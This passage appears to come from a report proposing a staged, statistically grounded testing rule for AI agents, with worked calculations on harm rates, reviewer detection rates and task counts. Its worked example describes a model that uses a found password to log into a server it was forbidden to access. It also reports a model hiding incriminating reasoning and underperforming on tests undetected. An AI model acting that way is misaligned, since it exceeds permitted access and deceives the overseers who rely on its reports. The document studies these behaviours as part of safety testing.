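1. They freeze one model version, including its weights, safeguards, tools and settings.
2. They choose the number of tasks before starting, with at least 30 distinct tasks at levels 1 and 2, and run each task ten times.
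3. After the last run, they wait seven days while reviewers check every transcript.
4. They move up only if the 95% upper limit on the harm rate, corrected for events that reviewers may have missed, is below the level's limit.
5. After any harm event, they stop all runs at that level and above until they know the cause. A second event at the same level closes it for that version.

The wait is useful only because reviewers read the transcripts during it. The UK AI Security Institute took three days to notice its incident, so a seven-day wait would have been long enough in that case. Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for months because nobody had looked.

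Suppose the model completes 30 tasks at level 1, ten times each, and the reviewers find no harm event. With ρ = 0.3, the 300 runs are worth about 81 independent ones, and the upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/81) = 3.6%

This is below 5%, so the result would pass at level 1, but it would fail at level 2, where the limit is 1%. (The beta-binomial model gives 2.3%, which leads to the same decisions.) By contrast, BOIN with a 5% target would have moved up after the first clean run.

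The testers still have to allow for missed events. They mix 20 transcripts of known harm events in with the real ones, and the reviewers catch 19. The true detection rate could be as low as 78.4%, the lower 95% limit for 19 out of 20. Dividing the 3.6% limit by 0.784 gives 4.6%, so the model moves up to level 2. If the reviewers had caught only 18, the corrected limit would have been just over 5%, and the model would have stayed at level 1.

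At level 2, the testers need more tasks, because even an unlimited number of runs of the same 30 tasks would leave an upper limit of 3% before the correction. The table assumes ten runs per task and the same detection rate.

| Limit on the harm rate | Tasks needed with no harm event | Tasks needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28 | 45 |
| 1% | 141 | 224 |

The testers therefore plan 141 tasks and 1,410 runs for level 2. This requirement is strict because even an AI model with a true harm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would have a 46% chance of at least one harm event in those runs under the beta-binomial model.

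### One harm event and one new version

Halfway through level 2, a task asks the model to fetch a file from a simulated server. In one run, the model finds a password and logs in to a different server, which it had been instructed not to access. A monitor ends the run, and the testers stop all work at levels 2 and 3.

Staff find that the first server was offline, so the task had no permitted solution. They copy the task into a sealed environment and run it 20 times with the server working and 20 times with it offline. The model never breaks the rules when the server works, but breaks them in six of the offline runs. Staff leave these repeats out of the count of harm events because they chose the task after seeing what happened.

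The cause is the model's tendency to break rules when it has no permitted way to succeed. A developer in a hurry could now repair the server, record an operational fault and carry on, but the repair would not change that tendency, and real users will also set impossible tasks. Anthropic's advice to confirm that every task has a solution is right for tests near real systems, but sealed tests should deliberately include some impossible tasks where the correct response is to stop.

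If the developer keeps the same version and tells users not to give it such tasks, the harm event stays in the count, and the testers need 224 tasks with no further event instead of 141. This second chance makes the rule somewhat less strict than it looks, because at a level whose true rate is exactly 1%, the risk of wrongly moving up rises from 5% to about 7.6%. A developer who wants to keep that risk at 5% has to plan for more tasks from the start.

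If the developer retrains the model instead, the new version starts again at level 1. Only results that call for caution carry over, so the harm event still counts against it and it has no clean runs. It therefore needs another 30 clean tasks at level 1, some of them impossible, and 224 at level 2, which comes to 2,540 runs. The testers can reuse most of the old tasks, but they should write new impossible ones, because the retrained model may have learned to handle only the examples that caused trouble.

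If the new version passes, it moves to level 3 with live access. The testers start with 30 tasks, run each one once, and review the transcripts before the next batch. Even if the harm rate were only 1%, a batch of 30 would have a 26% chance of containing a harm event. That is a lot of risk to impose on strangers, so the list of permitted websites and the monitor that blocks actions have to provide most of the protection. The developer could lower the limit at level 2 to 0.1%, but then the testers would need about 1,400 tasks without a harm event.

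### What the revised rule still assumes

The value of ρ comes from tests that did not measure harm events. If ρ were 0.6, within the range Mustahsan and colleagues found for agents, the 300 clean runs at level 1 would count as only 47 independent runs. The upper limit would be 6.2% before any correction, and the model would stay at level 1. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of the situations the model will meet. Anthropic had never tested the combination of circumstances that led to its incidents, and more tasks without that combination would not have revealed the problem.

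The detection rate is just as uncertain, and it may fall from one model to the next. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. Astra also succeeded when instructed to underperform on tests without being noticed. Testers therefore need to insert new transcripts for each version. Even then, these transcripts cannot show how often a model behaves well because it has recognised the test.

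A clean record at one level also does not show how the model will behave at the next. The rule assumes that harm becomes more likely or more serious gradually enough for results at level 2 to give some warning about level 3. If live access changes the model's behaviour abruptly, the first sign will be a harm event on a real website.

The rule also does not respond to growing ability. The attacks Astra carried out in its capability tests were assigned tasks, so the rule would not have counted them as harm events. A more capable model could pass every level while becoming far more dangerous if misused. A developer would still need capability thresholds like OpenAI's alongside the rule.

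Finally, somebody has to decide when the cause of a harm event is known, and the company's own staff have an interest in finding a cause quickly. When Anthropic reviewed its training tasks, it found that employees had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in use for longer. An outside board with the power to keep a hold in place would make that mistake less likely, but none of the three companies' policies gives an outside body that power over individual tests.
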